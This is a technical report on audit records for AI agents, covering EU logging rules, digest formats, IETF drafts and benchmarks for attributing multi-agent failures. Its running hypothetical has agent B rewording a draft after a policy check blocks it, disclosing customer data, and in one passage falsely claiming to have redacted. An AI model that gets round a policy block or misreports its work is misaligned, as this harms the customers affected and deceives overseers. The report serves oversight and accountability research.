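Suppose the lender's log for the email contains the run's start and end times, every tool call, and the blocked first draft. It names the outside service but omits the data the service returned. It doesn't record an approver or a link between agents A and B, and it has no protection against editing.

The table compares this log with the general rule in Article 12 and with the list for biometric identification, as if a similar list also covered credit agents. The table's judgements are interpretations of the text, since no authority has yet applied it.

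| Part of the record | General rule | Biometric list, by analogy | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end times | Sufficient | Sufficient | When the run took place |
| Blocked first draft | Sufficient, because it reveals a risk | Unaddressed | B's first attempt failed a policy check |
| Outside service named, returned data omitted | Arguable | Source sufficient, data missing | Where the data may have come from, but not what B received |
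| No approver | Unaddressed | Missing | Nothing about who approved the email |
| No link from A to B | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Nothing about who gave B the task |
| No protection against editing | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | The log is only as reliable as the lender |

The lender could reasonably argue that this log meets the general rule. It records that a policy check blocked a draft and that B then sent another, which is the kind of event the provider and the deployer need to know about. But the investigator could not trace the task to whoever started it or find out whether the employee had any part in the disclosure.

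A record can also show who was responsible and still fall short of the law. Suppose the lender keeps a complete, signed record of every email, including who approved it and why, but logs nothing when B only calculates a credit score. An investigator could assign responsibility for the disclosure, but the lender would probably be in breach of Article 12 because nobody could monitor B's scoring. The lender would probably also be in breach if it kept a perfect log but deleted it after five months without a legal reason.

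The Act does help establish responsibility by creating duties. A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the lender assigned an untrained person to approve emails, an investigator could find the lender in breach without knowing how carefully that person read the draft. A provider must also maintain a written framework of the responsibilities of its management and staff, which would show who was supposed to set up the redaction step.

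Failing to keep the log is also a breach. According to Help Net Security, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lender that destroyed its logs early could therefore be fined even if nobody established what caused the disclosure.

### Purposes or prescribed fields

The biometric list illustrates the case for a rule that states only purposes. Its fields suit a system that searches a database for a match, but an agent that writes emails has no match to record, and no field on the list would capture a delegation from A to B. If legislators had applied the list to every high-risk system, companies would be filling in fields that mean little for agents and leaving out the ones that matter. The general rule avoids this problem and covers agents even though it does not mention them.

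Kurtz and Krawiecka argue more broadly that regulation of AI agents tends to be too specific where the technology has moved on and not specific enough in newer areas, including responsibility among several agents. Rules that prescribe a record's fields can also force companies to collect personal data they don't need. A record of how long each employee took over each approval would help after a disclosure, but it would also let the lender monitor its staff all year.

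An argument for prescribed fields is that a purpose-only rule lets the lender decide what to log, even though the lender is also the party most likely to be blamed. The lender could leave out the approver in good faith, because none of the three purposes mentions approval. After an incident, it can argue that its log was appropriate to the system's purpose. An authority would need expert evidence to show otherwise, but could much more easily prove that a mandatory field was missing.

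A single field can also make a large difference. The missing approval field, for example, left two of the company's four rules undecidable. Prescribed fields would give two companies involved in the same incident at least some information in common.

As a compromise, EU law states the purposes of logging and leaves the details to standards, which are easier to revise. This is sensible for most of a log's content, but it leaves the most important fields to standards that are voluntary and still unfinished. The law can also require a few specific fields where mistakes are serious, as it does in the biometric list. For agents whose actions affect people outside the company, a comparable list might include who delegated the task, who, if anyone, approved the action, and the result of each policy check. These fields would not depend on which model or agent framework a company used, so they should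 go out of date more slowly than most technical requirements.

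## How records from different systems can be joined and compared

Even if the company and its contractor both record who approved the disclosed email, an investigator may not be able to tell whether their records agree. Suppose the company built agent A with LangGraph, and the contractor built agent B with CrewAI and runs it. B sends the email through the company's mail system, and each organisation records this in its own format. The table compares the two records, which are invented and do not show what either framework stores by default.

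| Level | Company's record | Contractor's record | Why comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | {"tool":"send","to":"Pat"} | {"to":"Pat","tool":"send"} | The fields are the same but the bytes differ |
| Steps | One entry for the request and its result | Two separate entries | The logs count different numbers of steps |
| Meaning | "Approved" means that the employee approved the text | "Approved" means that a policy check passed | One word stands for two facts |
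| Scope | Includes the approver, omits the skill | Includes the skill, omits the approver | Each record lacks a field that the other has |

### Three ways to write one digest

A digest depends on exact bytes, so the two lines in the first row produce different digests even though any program would read the same content from them. Companies can avoid this through canonicalisation, which means putting every record into a fixed form before computing its digest. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) does this for JSON, the text format in the table, by sorting the fields and fixing the spacing and number format. Under JCS, both lines become {"to":"Pat","tool":"send"}.

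Large numbers can still cause mismatches, because many programs store JSON numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³ − 1, or about 9 quadrillion. Such a program would read the account number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so two careful companies could compute different digests for the same account. The Agent Action Capsule, a record format that Mih maintains, rejects numbers beyond this limit.

Two companies can also compute the same digest but write it differently. The invoice example in the draft by Mih and colleagues has this SHA-256 digest:

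a89fbd2bd6f95cdb1ec27b6c7253770ff2a22220937cf065f6e45ef67b37e299

The table shows three ways to store it, with the first three bytes of each in hexadecimal notation.

| Form | Length | First three bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 32 bytes | a8 9f bd |
| Text, as printed above | 64 bytes | 61 38 39 |
| The same text after the prefix "sha256:" | 71 bytes | 73 68 61 |

The text form needs two characters for each raw byte, and its first byte is 61, the code for the letter "a". A person would recognise all three forms as the same digest, but software that signs them or computes a further digest from them receives three different inputs. For example, the software in the hardware attestation test described earlier appends the raw digest of a response to 32 zero bytes. If the contractor's software appended the text form instead, the results would not match, and an auditor might wrongly suspect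 tampering.

Mih and colleagues therefore forbid verifiers from substituting one form for another. They use the term *digest context* for everything a verifier must know before comparing two digests. The context includes the format's name and version, the fields covered, the canonicalisation rule, the hash algorithm, and how the digest is written. It also includes any fixed bytes a format adds so that a digest made for one purpose can't pass for one made for another. Two digests are directly comparable only if their contexts are compatible and someone has shown that the input bytes are identical.

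Mismatched contexts occur even within a single project. The public code for MachineMandate, the credential prototype, describes actions in two ways. One uses an identifier and an outcome, and the other uses a tool, an amount in euros and a recipient. Both use SHA-256 and a JSON canonicalisation rule, but they would produce different digests for the same payment.

Mih also reports that two independently written methods agreed on only a minority of shared test cases, but does not say how many cases there were. In Mih's example of such a mismatch, a simpler method matches the standard one only when the record contains no fields that the standard method excludes, no absent fields that it treats specially, and no numbers that it would reject. A company that tested only simple records would conclude that the two methods always agree.

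### Steps, amounts and times

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns an agent's session into a graph for human reviewers. LEDGER combines a tool call and its result into one node if they share an identifier. The contractor in the table keeps them as two entries, which is equally reasonable.

The choice affects any measure that counts steps. In the seven-step version of the email run, B's first attempt to send and the resulting block are separate steps. A log that omits both but contains the other five covers 5/7 of the steps, or 71%. If the contractor counts an attempt and its outcome as one step, the same log covers 5/6, or 83%.

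Larger groupings are harder to compare. In LEDGER, ordinary software extracts the underlying entries by fixed rules, but an AI agent reads the session and decides which nodes belong to a phase such as planning or validation. Kim and colleagues call the resulting structure an interpretation. Two organisations comparing their lists of phases would partly be comparing the judgement of two AI agents, so an investigator should go back to the underlying entries where possible.

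Mismatched amounts and times are a more familiar problem. The invoice example records €250 as 25,000 because it counts in cents. For the email, the company might record 10:04:07, when the mail system accepted the message, while the contractor records 10:04:02, when B made the request.

Mih and colleagues require a declared *basis* for every field that parties compare. For an amount of money, the basis includes the currency, the rounding rule, and whether the amount is before or after tax; for a time, it includes the event that the time marks. If a field has no declared basis, the verifier must report it as uncomparable and may not guess. Mih and colleagues warn that a silent conversion between units is the error most likely to pass every cryptographic check in their draft. This is plausible, because a verifier cannot determine from a valid signature on "25,000" whether the number means euros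 or cents.

### What "approved" and "completed" assert

The contractor recorded only that a policy check passed, but an investigator who matched fields by name would think that the contractor had confirmed the employee's approval. Both entries are true. Even identical formats would not prevent this mistake if the two companies filled in the same field according to different rules.

"Completed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that B requested the email, that the mail system accepted it, or that it reached the recipient. Mih and colleagues allow a record to claim a confirmed effect only if it includes a digest of a response that the software received. If the mail system never replied, the contractor must record the email as dispatched but unconfirmed, whatever its software assumes happened. If the company's own record shows that the email went out, the investigator could combine the two records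 without treating them as contradictory.

The opposite problem occurs when different words refer to the same thing. Wang and colleagues observe that a retrieved passage is called "evidence" in research on citations, "context" in research on retrieval, and a "taint source" in security research. A program that searched the contractor's log only for "evidence" could miss the passage.

Differences in scope can be useful because each record fills a gap in the other. The company knows who approved the email, and the contractor knows which skill supplied the data. But the scope of a digest limits what a match can show. In the first row of the table, the digest covers the tool and the recipient but not the text of the email, so both companies' digests would stay the same if someone replaced the text.

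### The email in PROV, PROV-AGENT and OpenTelemetry

One solution is to translate both records into an existing schema. PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes how something came about in terms of entities (such as a draft), activities (such as sending it) and agents (people, organisations or software). PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends PROV with types for AI agents, prompts and model calls. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a *span*, with a start time, end time and link to the operation that triggered it.

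The table shows how each schema would represent the email without any custom fields.

| Fact | W3C PROV | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sent the email | An activity associated with an agent | A tool call by an AI agent | A span for the tool call |
| The email came from the second draft | A derivation between two entities | As in PROV | Lost |
| B read the block notice before rewording | An activity that used an entity | A prompt, a model call and a response | A span for the model call; the text only if the company chose to store it |
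| A gave B the task | B acted on behalf of A | As in PROV | B's span sits under A's, if both companies pass on the identifier |
| The employee approved the second draft | An activity by a person, with nothing to mark it as an approval | As in PROV | Lost |
| The policy check blocked the first draft | An activity, with nothing to mark it as a block | As in PROV | A span, perhaps marked as an error |

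PROV is the best of the three at showing where data came from, which matters for a disclosure, but it has no standard way to express that a person approved an exact text. PROV-AGENT would help an investigator work out why B reworded the draft, but it adds little about permission or approval. OpenTelemetry is good for timing and for following an operation across systems. Its links show which operation triggered another but don't show which data ended up in the email.

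All three allow custom fields, so a company could easily add one for approvals. But the contractor's software could not interpret that field, so the original problem would return.

Translation can also introduce claims that neither company made. To convert OpenTelemetry spans into PROV, someone has to decide whether the email was derived from the data the outside service returned. The spans show only that the call to the service came first. If the conversion adds a derivation, the investigator may mistake that guess for something the contractor recorded.

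### Shared identifiers and matching digests

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four record types to cover what these schemas lack. Interaction records cover prompts and approvals, action records cover tool calls, delegation records cover the transfer of authority, and authorisation transition records cover changes in permission during a run. All four carry a trace identifier that passes from system to system, and each record refers to the event that led to it.

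In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. With linked records, an investigator could find where "cheap" disappeared from the request. Linking the records requires every system to pass on the identifier. If the third-party skill in the email case dropped it, the investigator would need another way to connect the outside service's record to the run.

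A digest doesn't have to be sent with the request, because each organisation can compute it afterwards from its own description of the action. But the digests will match only if both organisations described the action in exactly the same way. A shared trace identifier suggests that two records belong to the same run, while matching digests show that they describe the same action.

Mih and colleagues stress that a matching digest does not prove truth, authorisation or completeness. Anyone could compute the digest of an email that B never sent. The digest of a sent email is the same whether or not the employee approved it, and it cannot show that both companies left a second email out of their logs. A digest identifies a description of an action, so if B sent the same email twice, both actions would have the same digest unless the description included something unique, such as a message number.

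### Four separately verified answers

The August 2026 draft by Mih and colleagues uses these digests to join records without forcing them into one format. A different organisation can answer each of the draft's four questions in its own format. For the email, the results might be as follows.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agent permitted to act? | B's credential | Valid, and covers email to this customer |
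| Which person authorised this exact action? | The employee's signed approval | Valid signature, but for an earlier version of the text |
| What did the agent do? | The contractor's action record | Dispatched but unconfirmed |
| Did the software enforce the rules? | Signed evidence about the policy check | Missing |

A verifier checks each answer under the rules of that answer's format and reports the results separately. It must not combine them into a single "verified" result, because the valid credential would then hide the missing approval. Checking the contractor's record does not require trusting the company's signing key.

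The records can be joined in two ways. If they use compatible digest contexts, a matching digest is enough to link them. Otherwise, someone signs a cross-reference that names both formats and both digests. The signature proves only that the signer linked the records. If the contractor signed the cross-reference, the investigator should recompute both digests from the original descriptions and check that the descriptions refer to the same email. That may be impossible if either company has deleted its description.

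Each record can contain several digests with different roles. One identifies the email, another the employee's signed approval, and a third the exact bytes filed with a transparency service. A verifier must not assume that any two digests are equal or cover the same data.

After joining two accounts of the same action, the verifier compares their fields. Mih and colleagues allow three outcomes: *reconciled* if the fields agree on compatible bases, *divergent* if they disagree, and *indeterminate* if nobody has declared how one basis maps to the other. In the example below, both formats use the same definitions for the first two fields.

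| Field | Company | Contractor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Pat | Pat | Reconciled |
| Customers whose data the email contained | 1 | 3 | Divergent, by 2 |
| Approval | Employee approved | Policy check passed | Indeterminate |

A divergence can occur even when both signatures are valid, so it does not mean that verification failed. The verifier should report both values with the evidence for each. The investigator then knows which fact to check, and can open the email and count the customers. The indeterminate result prevents someone from accusing one of the companies of lying about the approval when the two had recorded different things.

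Reconciled fields can still be false. If B falsely claimed to have run the redaction step and both companies copied that claim into their logs, the logs would match but both would be wrong. Matching records are stronger evidence when the two parties observed the action separately, as when the contractor records the request and the mail system records what it received.

Two organisations can avoid some disputes by using bilateral attestation, in which each signs its part of the exchange. *Bilateral Agent Attestation* (Mih, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that orders goods from another company's agent. If either company later claims different terms, an investigator can check the claim against the record that both signed. This works only if both organisations adopt the method beforehand, and it would not help the recipient of the disclosed email, who signed nothing.

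### An unsettled set of drafts

The composition draft is an individual submission that the IETF has neither adopted nor made a standard. The latest version appears to be that of 16 August 2026, which expires in February 2027 unless replaced. Several of its authors maintain the formats it uses as examples. Mih maintains the Agent Action Capsule, Sokolov contributed the text on MachineMandate, and Schrock wrote the specification for approval receipts. The draft allows the use of other formats to answer the same questions, but its authors have an interest in an approach that keeps their own formats in use.

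Its practical record is still limited. The owners of three formats planned a joint test around the IETF's July meeting, but the test produced no valid result because they had not fixed all the inputs beforehand.

The composition draft defers to the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz where the two conflict, though the architecture is also an individual submission. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open how it relates to OpenTelemetry, and they describe the field names in their sample records as placeholders. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session at which the IETF could consider forming a working group to develop common models for audit records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

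Another candidate, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), proposes a separate architecture with five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. Sato also co-wrote the composition draft, which treats GAR as one possible source of evidence that the software enforced its rules. The draft cites three more proposals for logging or tracing agent actions. A company choosing a format in October 2026 therefore has no settled standard to follow and will probably need to translate its records later.

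### Testing the software that compares records

The program that verifies and compares records could be faulty. Mih and colleagues propose testing it with conformance vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct results. A positive vector is a valid set of records that the program should accept. A negative vector contains one deliberate defect, such as a new recipient alongside the digest for the old one.

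Each negative vector comes with a control that is identical except that it lacks the defect. The control is needed because a program might reject the vector for another reason, such as being unable to read the date. If the program rejects the vector and accepts the control, the defect caused the rejection. If it rejects both, the check for that defect may have stopped running.

The drafts use the term "condition-removed" in conflicting ways. Mih and colleagues use it for these controls, which they expect to pass. In the companion draft on testing methods, Mih uses it for an altered record that must fail, apparently because the missing condition is a requirement, not a defect. A developer who followed one draft while using tests written for the other could reverse the expected results.

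Each check returns one of five results.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The program ran the check and the condition held | The digest matches the email |
| Fail | The program ran the check and the condition did not hold | The digest belongs to a different email |
| Not evaluated | An earlier check failed, or the program did not attempt this one | The program rejected B's credential, so it never checked the credential's limits |
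| Unsupported | The program does not implement a format or rule that the check requires | It cannot interpret the contractor's format |
| Indeterminate | The program can read the records, but they do not settle the comparison | Neither time states which event it marks |

If the program could report only "pass" or "fail", it would have to report the last three as one or the other. A false pass could hide a problem, and a false fail could make an honest contractor look guilty.

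A test vector becomes *frozen*, or final, only after two programs maintained by different parties process the same bytes and match every expected result. If one program were enough, its author's misreading of the rules could become the official answer. Programs that share a library or a file of expected answers do not count as independent unless the test is about the shared part. Any change to the inputs, the expected results or the pinned versions creates a new set of tests that needs its own independent runs.

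### The first test pack

Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, published the first pack of 27 cases: one positive vector, thirteen negative vectors that cover these defects, and thirteen controls.

| Defect | Vectors | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action bytes, wrong form of digest, wrong referenced record, or missing digest context | 4 | Fail |
| Incompatible digest contexts | 1 | Indeterminate |
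| Missing or incompatible basis for a field | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Separate results merged or overwritten | 2 | Fail |
| Valid records that identify different actions | 1 | Fail |
| "Not evaluated" reported as a failure | 1 | Fail |
| Unknown format or rule that the policy requires | 2 | Unsupported |

The total score would be a poor measure of quality, because a program that always answered "pass" would get the positive vector and all the controls right, which is 14 of the 27 cases. The freeze rule avoids this problem by requiring a match on every case.

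In August 2026 the pack was still a candidate, because only its publisher had reported running it. No one else appears to have published a run by early October. Bu, who also co-wrote the composition draft, had replayed a separate set of tests for the Agent Action Capsule, but that does not count as a run of this pack.

An outside run would also show less than it might seem to, because the pack is tied to the July version of the draft. In that version, Mih and colleagues required every format to compute its digest with SHA-256 over JCS and left the rules for three of the four questions blank. In the August version, six weeks later, they let each format choose its own digest method and filled in the missing rules. Two of the pack's vectors concern the basis of a field, which the July text does not mention. A pack for the August version would count as new and would need two runs of its own.

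Independent runs might also expose ambiguities in the draft that are harder to find by rereading it. The draft's main text describes an incompatible format label as a "failed join", while the pack requires "indeterminate" for incompatible digest contexts. A developer working only from the main text could reasonably return "fail".

Passing every case would show only that a program handles those inputs correctly. It would not show that the companies had recorded every action, that the email reached anyone, that the program would handle a defect the pack does not include, or that a verdict based on the records blames the right party. The pack also does not test whether each format's own rules are sound, leaving that to the format's owner.

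### One schema or declared mappings

A common schema is the simplest solution in principle. Investigators would need to learn only one format, and a regulator could compare incidents across many companies. A common schema would also avoid the need to translate between formats. Ten formats make 45 pairs that might need reconciling, and a new version of one format could affect nine of them.

A common schema would not by itself make companies mean the same thing by "approved". It would need precise definitions and tests of how companies apply them. It would also have to cover agents that write emails, pay invoices and control machines, so it would probably end up either very general or full of optional fields. Converting old signed records into the new schema would also change their bytes, so the original signatures would no longer cover them.

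Mih proposes mappings instead. The owner of each format publishes a finite list that translates its values into a small shared vocabulary for each question. For ten formats, each shared vocabulary they use requires ten mappings, rather than 45 between pairs of formats. The verifier must not infer that two words are equivalent because they look similar, or count a value missing from the list as success. If the contractor introduced the value "auto-approved" without adding it to the mapping, the verifier could not treat it as approval.

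This approach still requires agreement on the shared vocabulary, which is a smaller common schema. Mih offers "authorized", "denied" and "conditional" only as examples of answers to the question of permission. The registry that would hold the mappings does not exist yet either.

A mapping can also erase the distinction between a person's approval and a passed policy check. Suppose a vocabulary had only one value for approval, and both the employee's approval and the passed policy check mapped to it. The verifier would report the records as reconciled, although only one of them shows that a person approved the email. Leaving the two formats unmapped would be better, because the verifier would then return "indeterminate". The owner of a format might even prefer a vague mapping if it makes the format's records easier to accept.

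Separate formats with mappings between them are the more realistic choice while the formats are changing this quickly. Even a small group of willing authors abandoned the single digest rule after six weeks, which suggests that they found uniformity difficult. Common definitions still seem worth the effort for a few facts that nearly every investigation needs. These include the delegation and approval fields suggested earlier for EU law, and whether the recorded outcome is a request or a confirmed effect.

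Whichever approach companies choose, they should keep the original records as well as the translated ones. LEDGER stores an unchanged copy of the session transcript and lists unrecognised entries instead of dropping them. An investigator who doubts a translated "approved" can then go back to the contractor's original entry and find that it refers to a policy check.

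## How to test whether the responsibility assigned is correct

Suppose both companies' records of the disclosed email pass every check, and an audit concludes that agent B breached its duty to redact. To find out how often such verdicts are right, a tester needs ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the verdict. Conformance vectors don't provide it because their expected results specify how a program should handle a record, not who caused a disclosure.

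Researchers have obtained ground truth by asking people to label failed runs, by planting errors in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and by building incidents with known causes. The table shows these methods applied to the email.

| Source of ground truth | Use in the email case | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Experts read the log and mark the steps that went wrong | What informed people conclude from that log | Whether a marked step caused the disclosure |
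| Planted error | Testers take a run that ended in a harmless email and make B skip redaction | That the run succeeded without the error and failed with it | Whether real errors resemble it, and who was at fault |
| Built incident | Testers program every party's duties and effects, then trigger a disclosure | Each party's causal part and breaches, under the testers' definitions | Whether the definitions and the simulation fit real incidents |

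### Labels from annotators

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for automatically finding the source of a failure among several agents. Annotators labelled each of its 184 failed runs with the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. A language model has to identify both from the log. Du and Chen report that the best published results are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

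Du and Chen repeated the test with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B. Depending on how the model went through the log, it found the right agent in 41% to 51% of runs and the right step in 26% to 34%. The step scores are about double the published score. Qwen2.5 was already available when the benchmark appeared, so the original result probably reflects the test's set-up as well as the models' limits.

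Low scores could also mean that the labels are wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the benchmark's definition formally. Suppose someone replaces the action at step *t* with a feasible correct one, keeps everything before it, and lets the system continue. If the run now succeeds, step *t* is a decisive error. The correct label is the earliest such step:

t* = min { t : correcting the action at step t makes the run succeed }

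The definition refers to a rerun, but Who&When's runs are static logs that nobody can execute again, so the annotators had to imagine what would have happened.

The definition also sometimes gives odd results. When two planners' orders are each enough to cause an accident, correcting either one would not prevent the accident, so the run has no decisive error. In the email case, the earliest qualifying step might not be an error. If agent A had asked the employee to write the email by hand, B would have disclosed nothing, but A did nothing wrong by delegating the task.

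A label that names one agent leaves out any other agent that failed to step in. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent other than the labelled one had a checking or coordinating role and stayed silent through the decisive error. They inferred these duties from the agents' role names, so the figure doesn't show that every silent agent was at fault.

### Whether one correct answer exists

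In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far experts agree on which steps contributed to a failure. They hired three people with at least five years' experience in AI and gave them 289 failed runs. Each expert independently went through every step, decided whether it had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total, and the resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all three opinions.

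| Experts who marked a step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

Some of this disagreement comes from the question, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on what counted as a correct strategy. An expert who marks every small fault will disagree with one who marks only serious ones. The researchers treat the differences as legitimate perspectives, but some may be mistakes.

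An example in the paper suggests another cause. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first and marks the step where they wrote code instead. Another finds it acceptable to start with code. The analysts agree on what happened but not on what the agents should have done. A written standard for the agents' duties would settle many such cases, although people could still dispute the standard.

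Annotators can agree closely on a narrower question. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether failures on a software engineering benchmark came from a limitation of the agent or a defect in the task, such as an unreliable test. Their agreement was 0.929 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A tester who wants reliable labels for the email should therefore ask whether the employee opened the draft before approving it, rather than who was to blame.

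MP-Bench also scores how closely a model's ranking of suspect steps matches the experts' ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. On the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 0.44, while a random ranking scored 0.13. On shorter runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that models had looked poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks assumed a single answer.

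That conclusion is too strong, because the ranking score gives partial credit and so isn't comparable with an accuracy of 14.2%, and 0.44 is still far from a match with the experts. But the experts' disagreement limits what a single label can prove. If only one expert in three would have marked a step, a model that fails to name it has not clearly made a mistake.

### Planting one error

An experiment can replace the annotator's judgement about what would have happened. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took successful runs, replayed the beginning of each exactly, and injected an error at a known step. The resulting test set has 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks and covers text, images and video.

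Each label in the dataset gives the agent, the step and one of 17 kinds of error, according to the dataset's description page, *whowhen pro*. In one simulated household task, for example, an agent has to put a mobile phone in a desk, and the label marks a reasoning error at step 6.

A failure that follows a planted error is better evidence of causation than an annotator's opinion, but chance can still produce a wrong label. Suppose an agent would complete a task in 80% of continuations from a certain point, and a tester plants an error there that has no effect. About 20% of the continuations would fail anyway. If the tester kept every failure, each would carry a label blaming the harmless error. The tester could catch this by continuing several times from the same point without the error and checking whether some runs still fail.

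*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro uses stored tool results and checks its browser replays. These measures reduce unwanted differences in the environment, but the model's later decisions can still vary by chance.

A run with only one planted error can still have more than one right answer. *DeFA* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, points out that some runs in the benchmark have several acceptable answers. One plausible reason is that a second agent was supposed to check the first agent's work and missed the planted error.

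Part of the benchmark may already be too easy. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and uses the 1,750 multi-agent text runs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), which built an earlier dataset by replay and fault injection, reported that leading reasoning models were generally below 10% accuracy. These results come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress.

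*DeFA* selected 300 text runs across eight frameworks, but could use only 89 of them to test whether a method finds the right agent. The others came from frameworks with a single agent, so they could only test whether a method finds when something went wrong. High accuracy on those runs is weak evidence that a method can identify which of several agents was responsible.

Who&When Pro covers multiple frameworks, but it isn't a controlled comparison between them. The household tasks, for example, are paired with ALFAgent, an agent built for them. If a method did better on ALFAgent's logs than on another framework's, the cause could be the task, the number of agents, or the log.

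Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) avoids this by using 1,140 naturally occurring failures, all reviewed by people. But because no errors were planted, it lacks experimental evidence that a particular step caused the failure.

Another limitation is that every run in Who&When Pro contains a planted agent error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and dropped 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Those 12 would show whether a method blames an agent even when none is at fault. On the remaining 88 runs, a method that always names a step would lose no points for doing so.

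### Scoring a diagnosis by repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do without a label. They score a diagnosis by whether acting on it rescues the run. The setting is the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A test works as follows:

1. A model reads the full log of a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action.
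2. The software restores the exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues by itself, five times.
4. As a control, the software does the same five times with the agent's original action.

The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. If the replacement leads to success in four of five continuations and the original action in one of five, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Without the original action as a control, the model would get credit for recoveries that the agent sometimes makes anyway.

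The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The five failures that no model repaired might each need two corrections, which the test doesn't allow, or the models might have missed a single correction that works.

Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif (2026), who found that always naming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. This is a strong reason to distrust scores based on labels, because a method could score well without analyzing the failures. In ReplayRCA, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

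Scoring by repair also allows several right answers. In the email case, a model could propose that B run the redaction step or that the employee refuse approval. Both would prevent the disclosure, so both would score well. This suits an engineer who wants to fix the system, but an investigator still wouldn't know whether the employee had failed in a duty, because the score rewards naming anyone who could have prevented the harm. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not identify even the earliest cause.

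The choice of failures limits the results further. The researchers kept only failures that an agent repeated in at least two of three attempts and seldom recovered from when restarted. Repeatable failures make a clear test, but the incidents that lead to disputes may include many that an agent would seldom repeat. The simulated shop can also restore its state exactly, which a company using an outside service usually can't do.

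### Incidents with known duties

Testing a finding of fault requires ground truth that includes duties as well as causes. Du and Chen's CulpaBench provides this for more than 1,000 simulated factory incidents, including the cases described earlier of two sufficient orders, preemption and a missing halt. It measures responsibility error, as the tampering tests do, so lower is better.

Audita had an error of 0.000 on every type of accident in the main comparison. A language-model judge that read the whole log had an average error of 0.303. Its error was 0.5 when two orders were each sufficient to cause the accident, because it could name only one of the two parties.

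Du and Chen also compared the methods on live language models, using the experiment with maths problems described earlier.

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Counterfactual test of one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers ("deployable") | 0.159 |

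Audita did slightly better without the correct answers because the version with the answers finds a breach when a solver follows its duties but makes an honest mistake. The deployable version, which doesn't have the answers, finds no breach in these cases. This matches the ground truth because Du and Chen chose to clear honest mistakes. A tester who counted them as breaches could have obtained a different ranking.

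The duty that Du and Chen gave the combining agent also explains why nearly all these failures had joint causes. They put the share at 95–98%, but their counts for the three sets of problems are 56 of 57 (98%), 43 of 47 (91%) and 39 of 41 (95%). The judge names only one party, so it was bound to lose marks on nearly every case.

### Who wrote the answer key

Du and Chen defined both CulpaBench's ground truth and Audita, the method that came closest to it. They computed the ground truth with separate software, which guards against programming errors, but that software applies the same ideas of cause and duty as Audita. Audita's error of 0.000 is therefore good evidence that it correctly implements its definitions, but much weaker evidence that courts or injured workers would accept its results.

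The live results support this reading. Without its duty rules, Audita's error rises to 0.408, matching the method that tests one step at a time. So its whole advantage over that simpler method comes from those rules, which also help define the correct answer. A fairer comparison would give every method the same list of duties and let each one name several parties.

Audita's lead over Shapley values is also small. The gap in error is 0.064, while the two errors had standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.042 across the three sets of problems. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111.

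Du and Chen ran one comparison with other people's labels, on Who&When. A cut-down version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of runs. Two versions of the judge did slightly better, and the third did about 10 percentage points better. Audita found the right step in 32.1% of runs, which was better than two of the three judge versions. This comparison puts Audita at a disadvantage because its reruns and signature checks don't work on static logs. Du and Chen claim only that Audita matches existing methods on Who&When.

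The judge's scores are also out of date. These tests used only open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which date from 2024, so the judge's error of 0.589 doesn't indicate how well a leading model of October 2026 would do.

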